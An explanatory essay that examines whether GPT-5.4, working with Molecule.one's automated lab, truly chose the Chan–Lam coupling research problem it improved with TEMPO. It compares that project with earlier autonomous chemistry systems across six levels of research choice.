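# How the research problem was chosen in the OpenAI–Molecule.one Chan–Lam coupling discovery

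## The June 2026 announcement and the chemistry behind it

On 17 June 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had improved Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-catalysed reaction that chemists use to make medicines. OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one had connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry software and automated laboratory. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant named TEMPO when one of the starting materials is a primary sulfonamide, a type of molecule common in medicines that couples badly. After 10,080 miniature test reactions, the best recipe with TEMPO gave an average yield of 25.2%, against 16.6% without it.

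Molecule.one goes further on its home page, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*. The company calls the project "a first for organic chemistry" and says that GPT-5.4 and Maria AI "picked the research area", drafted and scored the proposals, and carried out the laboratory work. But people at the company describe the choice of research area differently. Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project on the Molecule.one side, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026) that "we set the goal", and the goal he gives is already to improve Chan–Lam coupling. Piotr Byrski, the chief executive, credits GPT-5.4 with the topic, but the topic he named to Buntz, in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (2026), was "primary sulfonamide Chan-Lam coupling", which is narrower than the whole reaction.

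Readers need to know what the reaction does and where it goes wrong to understand which parts of the problem the AI chose and which parts people had settled before it started.

### What the reaction does

A coupling reaction joins two molecules with a new bond. In Chan–Lam coupling, one partner is a boronic acid, here a ring of carbon atoms (an aryl group) with a boron group, –B(OH)2, attached. The other partner has a hydrogen atom on nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur. The reaction removes the boron group and the hydrogen, and the ring attaches where the hydrogen was. This project concerns the nitrogen version, which makes carbon–nitrogen bonds, a common feature of medicines.

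The research groups of Dominic Chan, David Evans and Patrick Lam independently reported the reaction in 1998. *Catalytic Chan–Lam coupling using a 'tube-in-tube' reactor to deliver molecular oxygen* notes that their methods used stoichiometric copper acetate, meaning about as much copper as starting material. Later versions need far less. Chemists like the reaction because it can run at room temperature in open air with cheap copper, whereas rival methods need palladium.

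Chemists measure everything in a recipe against the limiting substrate, the starting material that will run out first. One equivalent means one molecule of something for each molecule of the limiting substrate, and mol% is the same ratio as a percentage, so one equivalent is 100 mol%. For example, a hand-run recipe in the project's preprint, *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, starts with 0.225 millimoles of sulfonamide, the limiting substrate. The 0.290 millimoles of boronic acid are then 1.29 equivalents. Copper at 10 mol% is 0.0225 millimoles, or one copper atom for every ten sulfonamide molecules, and TEMPO at one equivalent is 0.225 millimoles. The yield is the percentage of the limiting substrate that becomes the desired product, so 0.0675 millimoles of product would be a 30% yield.

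### Why the copper needs an oxidant

Vantourout, Miras and colleagues (2017), in *Spectroscopic studies of the Chan-Lam amination*, describe Chan–Lam coupling as a union of two nucleophiles, or electron-rich partners. This is unusual because most couplings pair an electron-rich partner with an electron-poor one, so the electrons balance. The older Ullmann reaction, which also uses copper to put nitrogen on a ring, works that way. In Chan–Lam coupling, two electrons are left over for every bond that forms, and the copper has to carry them away.

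It does so by changing its oxidation state, which chemists write as a Roman numeral: copper(II) has lost two electrons and copper(I) only one. The cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The ring moves from boron to a copper(II) atom, a step called transmetalation.
2. A second copper(II) atom takes an electron from the first. The copper with the ring on it is now copper(III), and the other has dropped to copper(I).
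3. The ring and the nitrogen leave the copper(III) together, as the finished product. That copper drops two steps, to copper(I).
4. Oxygen, or some other oxidant, turns both copper(I) atoms back into copper(II), and they can start again.

If step 4 fails, the reaction stops almost at once. Each product molecule uses up two copper(II) atoms, so 10 mol% copper can give a yield of at most 5%. Han, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A combined experimental and computational study of ligand-controlled Chan-Lam coupling of sulfenamides*, ran roughly this test on sulfenamides, which are relatives of sulfonamides. With 10 mol% copper, the yield was 87% under pure oxygen, 37% under air, and 8% under argon, which supplies no oxygen. They attribute the excess over the predicted 5% to measurement error or a trace of leaked air.

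Changing the gas made a large difference, which shows that the supply of oxidant can determine whether a Chan–Lam reaction works. It doesn't show that oxidant supply also limits the reaction with sulfonamides, which have other problems.

### Where sulfonamides and boronic acids go wrong

A primary sulfonamide carries the group –SO2NH2. Examples include the arthritis drug celecoxib and the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide. Attaching an aromatic ring to the nitrogen gives an N-arylsulfonamide, a type of molecule found in approved drugs for many diseases. Chemists classically make these by reacting an aniline with a sulfonyl chloride. But sulfonyl chlorides react with water, and Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025) add in *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model* that both reagents may damage DNA. Coupling the ring directly to a primary sulfonamide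 would avoid both reagents.

The group's own chemistry makes the coupling difficult. Nitrogen forms the new bond with its spare pair of electrons, but the neighbouring sulfur, with its two oxygens, pulls those electrons towards itself, making the nitrogen a weak nucleophile. The nitrogen also starts with two hydrogens, so the product still has one and can react again, which puts two rings on the nitrogen where the chemist wanted one. Results also vary considerably between substrates. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the nitrogen partner's tendency to bind to copper, possibly at every step of the cycle.

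When they searched the literature, they found only 19 examples of primary sulfonamides in Chan–Lam coupling, spread over 18 papers and patents. They then ran 3,904 reactions. In the first screen, about 28% of the reactions yielded less than 10% of the possible product, but the team eventually found a recipe that worked well for nearly all the sulfonamides it tried. Their paper came out in January 2025. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* that the model's training data run to 31 August 2025. Human chemists had therefore described this gap in print, explained why it mattered and partly filled it before the model could have chosen it. That doesn't settle who chose the problem for this project, but it limits how far the choice can count as a discovery.

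The boronic acid can undergo oxidative deboronation, in which the carbon–boron bond breaks and an –OH group replaces the boron, giving a phenol. Because the phenol has an O–H group, it can itself undergo Chan–Lam coupling with a second, intact boronic acid. This forms an unwanted ether, so two molecules of boronic acid are lost in total. To compensate, chemists add an excess, and Rzymkowski and colleagues give 1.5 to 3 equivalents as the usual range. At 3 equivalents, at least two thirds of the boronic acid cannot end up in the product, which is expensive when the boronic acid itself took several steps to make.

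Vantourout and colleagues tested two nitrogen partners that couple easily and found that side reactions consumed about half of the boronic acid, even in runs with excellent yields. Most of the loss in those tests came from protodeboronation, in which a hydrogen replaces the boron, and a smaller part came from oxidation.

A stronger oxidant might restore the copper faster, but it might also destroy more boronic acid. A chemist would want something that restores the copper faster without destroying much more of the acid.

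TEMPO is a plausible candidate. It is a stable radical, with an unpaired electron on a nitrogen–oxygen group. Most radicals react with whatever they meet, but four methyl groups shield TEMPO's reactive spot, so it is stable enough to store as an orange-red solid. Chemists use it with copper to turn alcohols into aldehydes, and they also add it to reactions to find out whether radicals take part. Rzymkowski and colleagues saw more product and less deboronation when they added it, and they say the reason needs further study. The best recipe uses 2 equivalents of TEMPO with 20 mol% copper, or ten molecules of TEMPO for each atom of copper, which is a large amount for an additive.

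### GPT-5.4, Maria and the chemists

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, on 5 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*) and has since superseded it. OpenAI dates the project's first prompt to 4 March, a day before the launch, so the team presumably began with early access.

Maria AI is Molecule.one's software, which the company describes as chemistry models working together as an agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks in several steps. It directs Maria Lab, an automated laboratory for high-throughput experimentation, which means running thousands of tiny reactions side by side. The lab can run 12,000 reactions a week, according to Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* page. The company also has a private dataset from 400,000 reactions.

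Each reaction in this project had a volume of 28.6 microlitres and contained about 0.4 micromoles of sulfonamide, roughly a tenth of a milligram. A reaction this small makes too little product to purify and weigh. The laboratory instead passes each mixture through instruments that separate the components and record how they absorb light, then estimates the yield from the size of the signal.

In OpenAI's account, people took part at nearly every stage of the workflow. Scientists wrote the prompts, including grading prompts for scoring ideas and steering prompts for redirecting GPT-5.4 between phases. GPT-5.4 then generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Human chemists read the few top-ranked proposals and sent four to the laboratory. For those four, Maria AI wrote the detailed instructions, ran the reactions and analysed the raw data, and GPT-5.4 used the results to propose a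 second round. The chemists corrected some details along the way. Their largest correction was to drop DMSO, a common solvent, because they feared it would react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. They also prepared materials, tested TEMPO by hand on 14 pairs of starting materials at a larger scale and, by Byrski's account, wrote the manuscript. OpenAI calls the workflow "near-autonomous" and says it chose "near" because people still made important decisions.

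According to Molecule.one's home page, GPT-5.4 and Maria AI picked the research area together. That fits poorly with OpenAI's description, in which Maria AI takes over only after the chemists have selected a proposal. Scientists who work with Maria, rather than the software itself, wrote the prompts. Neither company has explained what part, if any, the software had in choosing the topic.

### Six levels of choice

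Much of the disagreement arises because "research area" is a loose phrase. It helps to split a problem like this one into six decisions, from the broadest to the most specific. The middle column of the table shows these decisions for a household example, removing limescale with acid.

| Level of choice | Limescale | The Chan–Lam project |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Household cleaning | Medicinal chemistry |
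| Reaction class | Dissolving limescale with acid | Chan–Lam coupling |
| Aim | A product that is cheap to make in bulk | A reaction better suited to large-scale manufacturing |
| Substrate class | The mix of scale and soap on shower glass, which acid alone removes badly | Primary sulfonamides |
| Variable to change | Something added to the acid | An added oxidant |
| Candidates and amounts | Five detergents at three strengths | Ten oxidants, then TEMPO from 0.25 to 2 equivalents |

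A reaction class is a family of reactions that form the same kind of bond in the same way. Each decision tends to narrow those in the rows below it, though a chemist might follow a different order, such as choosing a substrate first and then looking for an aim.

Choosing a reaction class and choosing an additive call for different kinds of judgement. Researchers can test ten oxidants on the same plates with the same starting materials and rank them by yield. A useless oxidant will show up in the results, and testing it takes few reactions. In the first of the project's two screens, each recipe ran on 96 pairs of starting materials, so a bad recipe used up 96 of the 5,088 reactions.

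Experiments alone cannot determine which class of reaction is most worth studying. Whether Chan–Lam coupling deserves three months of work more than, say, a method for making carbon–carbon bonds depends on what chemists need, how much other groups have already done and what the laboratory can measure. A poor choice would waste all 10,080 reactions, and the results might never reveal the mistake, because yields can rise in a reaction that few people want to run. The choice also affects every later decision. Copper needs an oxidant in Chan–Lam coupling, so the oxidant is a natural thing to vary. Whoever chose the reaction therefore made it much more likely that TEMPO would be tested, without having thought of TEMPO.

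But choosing what to improve within a reaction class also matters. Naming a popular reaction is quick, but finding a weakness in it that is worth ten thousand experiments takes reading and some taste. When a supervisor tells a doctoral student to improve a reaction, the student usually gets the credit for the idea that works.

Molecule.one's sentence can therefore look true or false depending on what "research area" means. If it means the substrate class, the sentence agrees with Byrski and with OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.4 "independently identified primary sulfonamides". If it means the reaction class, the sentence conflicts with Jastrzębski's account of who set the goal. Humans certainly chose the field, since OpenAI writes that it "deliberately scoped this work to a legitimate medicinal-chemistry problem", partly as a precaution against misuse.

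For the lower levels, the evidence includes more than company statements. OpenAI also released an edited summary of the model's reasoning, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*. OAI-M1-03 is the companies' label for the proposal that led to TEMPO. The summary marks where chemists stepped in, but it can't serve as a transcript.

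## Earlier autonomous chemistry systems and the goals they were given

Laboratories that plan and run their own experiments existed more than a decade before GPT-5.4. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes automated experiments, in which machines do the handling and researchers make the decisions, from autonomous ones, in which the machines also interpret the measurements and decide what to do next. Neither definition mentions who chooses the problem, so a laboratory can count as fully autonomous even if people chose the reaction, the aim and every available chemical.

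The older systems are a useful comparison for Molecule.one's sentence about the research area. Whether GPT-5.4's choice of primary sulfonamides was a real step depends on whether machines had already been choosing their own substrates and aims. Most of these systems chose little more than amounts and temperatures, but a couple don't fit that pattern neatly.

### Adam and the yeast genes

Adam was a robot for yeast genetics rather than chemistry, but its makers had to answer an objection that applies to every machine here. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, gave it the problem of orphan enzymes. Enzymes are proteins that speed up reactions in cells. Biologists call an enzyme an orphan when they believe its reaction takes place but don't know which gene encodes the enzyme.

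The researchers decided in advance to study the orphan enzymes in yeast and to measure the yeast's growth. They also wrote a logical model of yeast metabolism, with about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites (the small molecules that cells make and use up), and supplied a general database of genes and proteins. According to the University of Cambridge, scientists there helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions.

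Within those limits, Adam worked in a cycle:

1. The software took a reaction in the model that had no gene attached to it, and used standard bioinformatics tools to find yeast genes that might encode the enzyme.
2. For each candidate gene, it selected a mutant strain that lacks the gene, along with metabolites that should affect the mutant and normal yeast differently if the hypothesis was right.
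3. Robot arms took the strains from a freezer and grew them with and without the metabolites, while plate readers recorded the growth at least every half hour.
4. Statistical software compared the growth curves and worked out how well they fitted the hypothesis.

Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its results supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. When the researchers then searched the literature, they found strong evidence for six of the others, so those enzymes had never been orphans. King and colleagues reasonably treat these six as a check on the method, but the six also show that Adam's incomplete database led it to list answered questions as open. The team tested three of the genes by hand, all for one enzyme in the pathway that makes the amino acid lysine, and confirmed them. They think this may solve a 50-year-old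 puzzle.

The objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote that the Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Applied to Adam, the objection is that its discoveries were already implicit in how people had formulated the problem. King and colleagues accept that Adam's findings were "of a modest kind" but deny that they were trivial.

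Lovelace's objection seems much stronger when applied to Adam's questions than to its answers. Nobody could have derived the 12 new results from the program without doing the experiments. But every question Adam tested followed a template that people had written, "does this gene encode that enzyme?"

### How a machine searches a fixed menu

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for better photocatalysts for producing hydrogen from water. Photocatalysts are materials that use light to drive a reaction. Over eight days, the robot moved around the laboratory, carried out 688 experiments and found mixtures six times more active than the ones it started from.

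People had chosen the reaction, the aim and the ten variables. The robot's software chose their values using Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for finding the best option among many when each test is expensive.

Machine learning in the laboratory often amounts to learning a map from inputs to an outcome, as Oh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future*, describe it. The input might be a recipe and the outcome its yield. The chemist doesn't know the map, and each point on it costs an experiment. Bayesian optimisation spends those experiments like this:

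1. People write the menu, which lists the variables and the settings each may take, and they name one number to maximise.
2. The laboratory tests a few recipes from the menu.
3. A statistical model predicts the result of every untested recipe and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Recipes far from any tested one get a large uncertainty.
4. A formula turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score. A recipe can score well because it looks good or because there is little evidence about it yet.
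5. The laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score, and the model updates its predictions. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until nothing left on the menu looks likely to beat the best result, or until the money runs out.

Suppose a chemist wants the best temperature for a reaction and allows five options: 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 °C. Before any experiment, the model predicts a yield of 40% at every temperature, give or take 20 percentage points. It also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between yields at neighbouring temperatures, so if the yield at one temperature differs from the prediction, the model shifts its prediction for the next temperature by half the difference.

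The laboratory tests 20 °C and gets 20%, then tests 60 °C and gets 60%. The result at 60 °C is 20 points better than the prediction. Half of that carries over to 80 °C, where the prediction rises to 50%, and a quarter reaches 100 °C, where it rises to 45%. At 40 °C, the good result on one side and the bad result on the other cancel out. The simplest scoring formula adds the uncertainty to the prediction:

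| Untested temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 40% | 15 | 55 |
| 80 °C | 50% | 17 | 67 |
| 100 °C | 45% | 19 | 64 |

The next experiment is therefore at 80 °C. If it gives 70%, the prediction for 100 °C rises to 55% with an uncertainty of 17, for a score of 72. That is slightly higher than 70, so 100 °C is tested next, but it gives only 50%. The last option, 40 °C, still scores 55, which is below 70, so the search stops with 80 °C as the answer.

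Saving one experiment out of five is a small gain. The method is more useful when there are many possible combinations. Ten variables with five settings each give 9,765,625 combinations, which is more than any laboratory would test.

Suppose a pinch of some salt would have raised the yield to 95%. The menu has no column for salt, so no recipe containing it will ever get a score, however many experiments are run. The search will find the best temperature for the reaction without salt, and the uncertainties will shrink as it does. The method can handle salt, but only after someone thinks of it and adds a column.

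The number to maximise has the same limitation. If an impurity makes the product useless, a search that measures only yield will keep raising the yield anyway. The calculation also doesn't account for whether anyone needs the product.

The chemistry robot in *Digitizing chemical discovery with a Bayesian explorer for interpreting reactivity data* holds up to 24 starting materials, which make 276 possible pairs and 2,024 possible sets of three. A good search may well find a combination that no chemist would have tried, but only among the materials that people loaded onto the machine. Of the levels of choice described in the previous section, Bayesian optimisation covers only the lowest, candidates and amounts, and somebody else has to make the other choices.

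### One recipe for many substrates

The earlier project most similar to the Chan–Lam project is probably a search for better Suzuki couplings. Suzuki coupling also starts from a boronic acid, but it uses palladium and makes carbon–carbon bonds. In *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*, Angello and colleagues (2022) aimed to find a single set of conditions that would work for many different pairs of starting materials.

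Finding a general method calls for a different score, the average yield across substrate pairs. Suppose one recipe yields 90%, 90%, 0% and 0% on four pairs, and another yields 55% on all four. The first recipe is better for a chemist who cares only about the first pair, but the second is better for one who wants a general method, because its average yield is 55% rather than 45%.

Angello and colleagues couldn't test all the possible reaction conditions on every pair of starting materials, so they first chose a representative subset of each. Robots ran the reactions, and a machine-learning model selected experiments to reduce the uncertainty in its predictions. The conditions they found gave twice the average yield of a widely used benchmark.

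OpenAI's main result is also an average over many substrate pairs, so neither the aim of generality nor the use of an average to pursue it was new in 2026. The Suzuki team chose the reaction themselves and knew its problem before they started. In the Chan–Lam project, OpenAI credits GPT-5.4 with identifying the reaction's weakness, which no part of the Suzuki workflow had to do.

### Language models that use laboratory tools

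Large language models changed this in 2023. Because they output text, they can suggest adding a salt even if nobody has listed salt as a variable. Two systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4 showed how this could work in chemistry.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that connected GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals, a program that runs code, and laboratory robots. In one test, the researchers supplied a set of reagents and chose the reaction classes, asking for a Suzuki coupling and a Sonogashira coupling. Coscientist looked up the conditions, picked suitable partners from the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the code for the robot.

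ChemCrow, by Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools, such as a route planner and a safety check. Its users asked it to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent, without naming a molecule or a reaction. ChemCrow chose DEET, found a route to it and sent the procedure to a robotic laboratory.

Three years before the Chan–Lam project, ChemCrow chose reactions, but only to make known molecules. It did not judge whether chemists ought to study those reactions, and the results could not have taught anyone anything new about them. Choosing a reaction as a research topic means judging that something about it is unsatisfactory and that the problem is worth months of work.

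### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

The second awkward case is A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating solid ingredients. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run with 57 target materials. The case is awkward because a program drew up most of the target list.

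The program started from the Materials Project, a database of computed materials, and kept compounds that existed only as predictions and looked stable or nearly so. It dropped anything radioactive, toxic or very rare, and anything outside a list of manageable types such as oxides and phosphates. It also dropped compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a text-mined collection of more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 looked stable in air. The researchers then picked the 57 with readily available ingredients.

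People wrote each of those filters and did the last step by hand. The program could not propose a sulfide or a radioactive oxide, just as the temperature search could not propose salt. Szymanski and colleagues write that researchers "initialized the A-Lab by proposing 57 target materials".

The machine had more control over the recipes. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five sets of ingredients, and another model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured them by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern characteristic of the crystals in a sample. If the target made up less than half of the powder, an algorithm searched for a better route.

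That algorithm assumes that solids usually react two at a time. If an intermediate product is almost as stable as the target, little energy remains to drive the last step, which tends to stall, so the algorithm avoids ingredients that form such intermediates. The synthesis of one calcium iron phosphate had stalled at intermediates that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive the final step. A different route left 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

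By the corrected count, A-Lab tested 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 targets, 30 of them with recipes based on the literature. The algorithm improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the literature recipes had failed to make.

The abstract of the original A-Lab paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported "41 novel compounds" from 58 targets. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reviewed the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites two of their objections, that automated Rietveld analysis is unreliable and that the A-Lab work neglected compositional disorder.

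Rietveld analysis adjusts a computed diffraction pattern until it fits the measured one. Different compounds can have similar patterns, so a decent fit doesn't prove that the target is there. Disorder makes this worse, because two metals in a real crystal may share the same positions at random, while databases of computed materials list an ordered version in which each metal has its own place. A "new" ordered compound on the target list may therefore be a known disordered compound described differently.

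In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction*, acknowledging that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation". They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been included in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40, while the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers checked this work after publication.

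The critics largely won the argument over novelty. The corrected paper says that, for many of the targets, the same or closely related compositions had been reported experimentally before. Most of the compounds A-Lab originally reported making are still on its list, though the evidence is the team's own reanalysis. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still gives the original figures of 41 new compounds from 58 attempts.

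A research problem can also be new to the machine without being new to science. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, had already described the sulfonamide gap.

### Chemistry without a single score

Bayesian optimisation needs a number to maximise, and a lot of chemistry doesn't have one. A chemist who mixes new building blocks to see what forms may get several products, and the most interesting one may not be the most abundant. Dai and colleagues, also at Liverpool, point out that closed-loop optimisation is poorly suited to this sort of work without a "simple quantitative 'novelty' or 'importance' metric". Choosing a research topic has the same problem, because no instrument measures importance.

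They replaced the single score with pass-or-fail rules. Mobile robots carried samples from an automated synthesiser to a mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules, and a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which gives information about their structure. Chemists set the pass mark for each instrument before the run.

In the first run, the system tried to make six ureas and thioureas, types of compound common in medicinal chemistry, and five passed. The rest of the decision was simple arithmetic. According to the *Supplementary Information* by Dai and colleagues, the software writes such a result as a row of ones and zeros, and the synthesiser multiplies the volumes for the next stage by them, so nothing is added to a failed reaction.

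The robots then made larger batches of the five and used them in two more kinds of reaction. One product formed an unexpected ring. It passed because it had the same mass as the intended molecule, and the rules used only the mass spectrometer's results at this stage. Chemists noticed the ring when they inspected the NMR data themselves.

A second, more open-ended run tried all 18 combinations of three building blocks of one type, three of another and two metals. The rules accepted any symmetrical assembly with a plausible mass, rather than checking for one expected product. Two products went through six repeat syntheses each, and the robots then tested whether they could hold small guest molecules. By the program's rules, a cage-shaped molecule held three of the six guests, and the other product held none.

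This is closer to discovery than tuning a temperature, because nobody had specified which assembly the robots should look for. Still, Dai and colleagues write that although the syntheses were autonomous, "the choice of chemistry was not". They list selecting the chemistry and setting the discovery goals among the human tasks, and compare the platform to a self-driving car, which needs a person to give it a destination. Setting up each workflow took about a day, which they argue doesn't reduce the platform's autonomy once it is running. That is a reasonable way to define autonomy, but by the same reasoning the platform shouldn't be credited with choosing the research goals.

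Andrew Cooper, one of the Liverpool chemists, told The Engineer in *AI-driven mobile robots cooperate to conduct chemical synthesis* that the robots had less contextual breadth than a trained researcher and that the system in its current form "won't have a 'Eureka!' moment".

### GPT-5 and the glowing protein

Before working with Molecule.one's automated laboratory, OpenAI began a project in the summer of 2025 with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds robotic laboratories. They studied cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins by running a cell's protein-making machinery outside the cell. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, calls the laboratory the "Waymo" of biology, after the robotaxi company. Researchers set the objective, and the AI designs experiments to meet it.

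The objective was to make a form of green fluorescent protein, which comes originally from jellyfish, more cheaply. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says the best experiment in biology is hard to find and hard to verify. The team therefore picked a protein whose green glow gives a fast, clear signal. People had good reason to choose a problem that suited the measurement, because a model can't learn much from thousands of results that nobody knows how to interpret.

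GPT-5 designed the mixtures, read the results and proposed the next round, taking about an hour each time. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 compositions over two months. The cost of the protein fell by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark from the Stanford University laboratory of Michael Jewett, who called the result "a pretty big deal".

When the team gave GPT-5 some new reagents to work with, it tried to fit in as many as possible and ended up specifying a negative volume of water. Ginkgo's staff ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. An ordinary Bayesian search wouldn't have made this mistake, because people would have set its minimum volume at zero. A language model that isn't restricted to preset options can suggest useful ingredients nobody listed, but it can also suggest impossible amounts, which is one reason to have chemists read the proposals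 before the robots start.

Like the later Chan–Lam project, the Ginkgo project combined an OpenAI model with a partner's robots, ran thousands of small reactions and used the results to plan the next ones. GPT-5 had wide freedom to vary the mixture but, as far as the published account shows, could not choose the topic.

### Who decided what before June 2026

*AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (Coley, 2026) describes the best autonomous laboratories as "fenced-in explorers". Connor Coley, an MIT chemical engineer who has built such systems, thinks they move quickly and reliably inside a well-defined search space, but that their equipment limits which hypotheses they can generate. He hopes that better laboratories will free people to define the goals of research.

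Coley's essay is a short personal assessment, not a survey, so it doesn't rule out a laboratory that had already picked its own topic. It does suggest that an expert in early 2026 would have found such a laboratory unusual. His point about equipment would apply even to a machine free to choose any topic, because its laboratory would still have to be able to run the experiments and measure the results.

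The table below compares the systems across the six levels of choice. "People" means researchers made the decision or wrote the list that determined it. Some of the levels fit loosely. For Adam, "reaction class" refers to the type of question and "substrate class" to the enzymes. For A-Lab, "substrate class" refers to the target materials. The ChemCrow row describes the insect repellent task. Neither that task nor Coscientist's couplings involved changing a variable to see its effect.

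| System | Field | Reaction class | Aim | Substrate class | Variable to change | Candidates and amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (2009) | People | People | People | People | People | Machine: genes and metabolites to test |
| Liverpool robot (2020) | People | People | People | People | People | Machine: values of ten variables |
| Suzuki search (2022) | People | People | People | People | People | Both: people drew up the options, a model picked experiments |
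| Coscientist (2023) | People | People | People | People | None | Machine: reagents and volumes |
| ChemCrow (2023) | People | Machine | People | Machine | None | Machine: procedure |
| A-Lab (2023) | People | People | People | Both: a program applied filters that people wrote | People | Machine: ingredients and temperatures |
| Liverpool robots (2024) | People | People | People | People | People | People; the machine chose which reactions to continue |
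| GPT-5 at Ginkgo (2025–26) | People | People | People | People | People | Machine: composition of the mixture |

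## What the prompts of March 2026 fixed and what they left open

In almost all of the earlier systems, people chose the reaction class before the machine started, and said so plainly. OpenAI and Molecule.one have given several accounts of how Chan–Lam coupling was chosen, and these don't quite agree. If people prompted GPT-5.4 to improve Chan–Lam coupling, the model was free to make choices only within a reaction they had already chosen. If they prompted it to find a reaction worth improving, it did something that none of the earlier systems had done.

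Neither company has published the prompts, so the evidence about them comes from statements by people at the two companies and from the edited summary of the model's reasoning.

### Six descriptions of the goal

| Source | Description | Who named Chan–Lam coupling? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announcement, second paragraph | "to improve one of several important reaction classes" | Unclear |
| OpenAI, announcement, third paragraph | "improving Chan–Lam coupling for process chemistry" | Apparently people |
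| OpenAI, preamble to the edited reasoning | Whether strategy X can improve reaction class Y | People, in the one example given |
| Jastrzębski | "to improve Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing" | People ("we set the goal") |
| Byrski, to Buntz | GPT-5.4 proposed the topic, "primary sulfonamide Chan-Lam coupling" | Unclear |
| Molecule.one, home page | GPT-5.4 and Maria AI "picked the research area" | The AI, if "area" means the reaction class |

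OpenAI gives its two versions in consecutive paragraphs of the same announcement and calls both goals open-ended. The phrase "one of several" is ambiguous. GPT-5.4 may have chosen from a list of reactions it was given, or people may have run a separate prompt for each reaction and hoped that at least one would improve. In the second case, the model did not choose the reaction.

The accounts agree better on the aim. Process chemistry turns a laboratory recipe into one that a factory can run, so OpenAI's "process chemistry" and Jastrzębski's "large-scale manufacturing" mean the same thing. Process chemists worry about reagent prices, copper left in the product and solvent disposal, while a medicinal chemist who needs a few milligrams each of fifty molecules cares more that the reaction works on all fifty. People set the manufacturing aim, but it only loosely constrained the project. OpenAI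 presents the result mainly as an advance for medicinal chemists and writes that the work doesn't establish whether the method works under manufacturing conditions.

Jastrzębski's sentence is probably the best piece of evidence about the reaction class. His company gains when the AI gets the credit, so he had little reason to exaggerate the human part. He offers the sentence to show how broad the goal was. But he wrote it in July, commenting on the reasoning behind one proposal, and may have been describing only the prompts that led to that proposal.

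Byrski's answer to Buntz leaves open whether GPT-5.4 proposed the whole phrase "primary sulfonamide Chan-Lam coupling" or only "primary sulfonamide". He makes a much stronger claim in XYZ's *The race to build the AI scientist*, an interview with a Polish outlet, where he says a language model and a laboratory did this "without a critical role for humans". OpenAI contradicts him, writing that human judgment "remained essential". What the chemists did, from writing the prompts to choosing the experiments, supports OpenAI's account.

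### Filling in X and Y

The prompts followed a template that asked GPT-5.4 whether some "high level strategy X can be usefully applied to improve reaction class Y", in the words of OpenAI's preamble. In OpenAI's only example, X is increasing the substrate scope (getting the reaction to work on more kinds of starting material) and Y is Chan–Lam coupling.

If chemists used the template as OpenAI describes it, the prompt fixed the reaction class before GPT-5.4 responded. A model given "Chan–Lam coupling" as Y can conclude that the strategy won't help, or find a better one, but it can't switch to another reaction, such as Suzuki coupling, without ignoring the question.

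Someone had to fill in the blanks in the template, and Jastrzębski writes that "our chemists" did the prompting. A chemist may have first asked GPT-5.4 for a list of reactions worth improving and then pasted its answers into the template. This would best support Molecule.one's claim, but nobody at either company has described anything like it.

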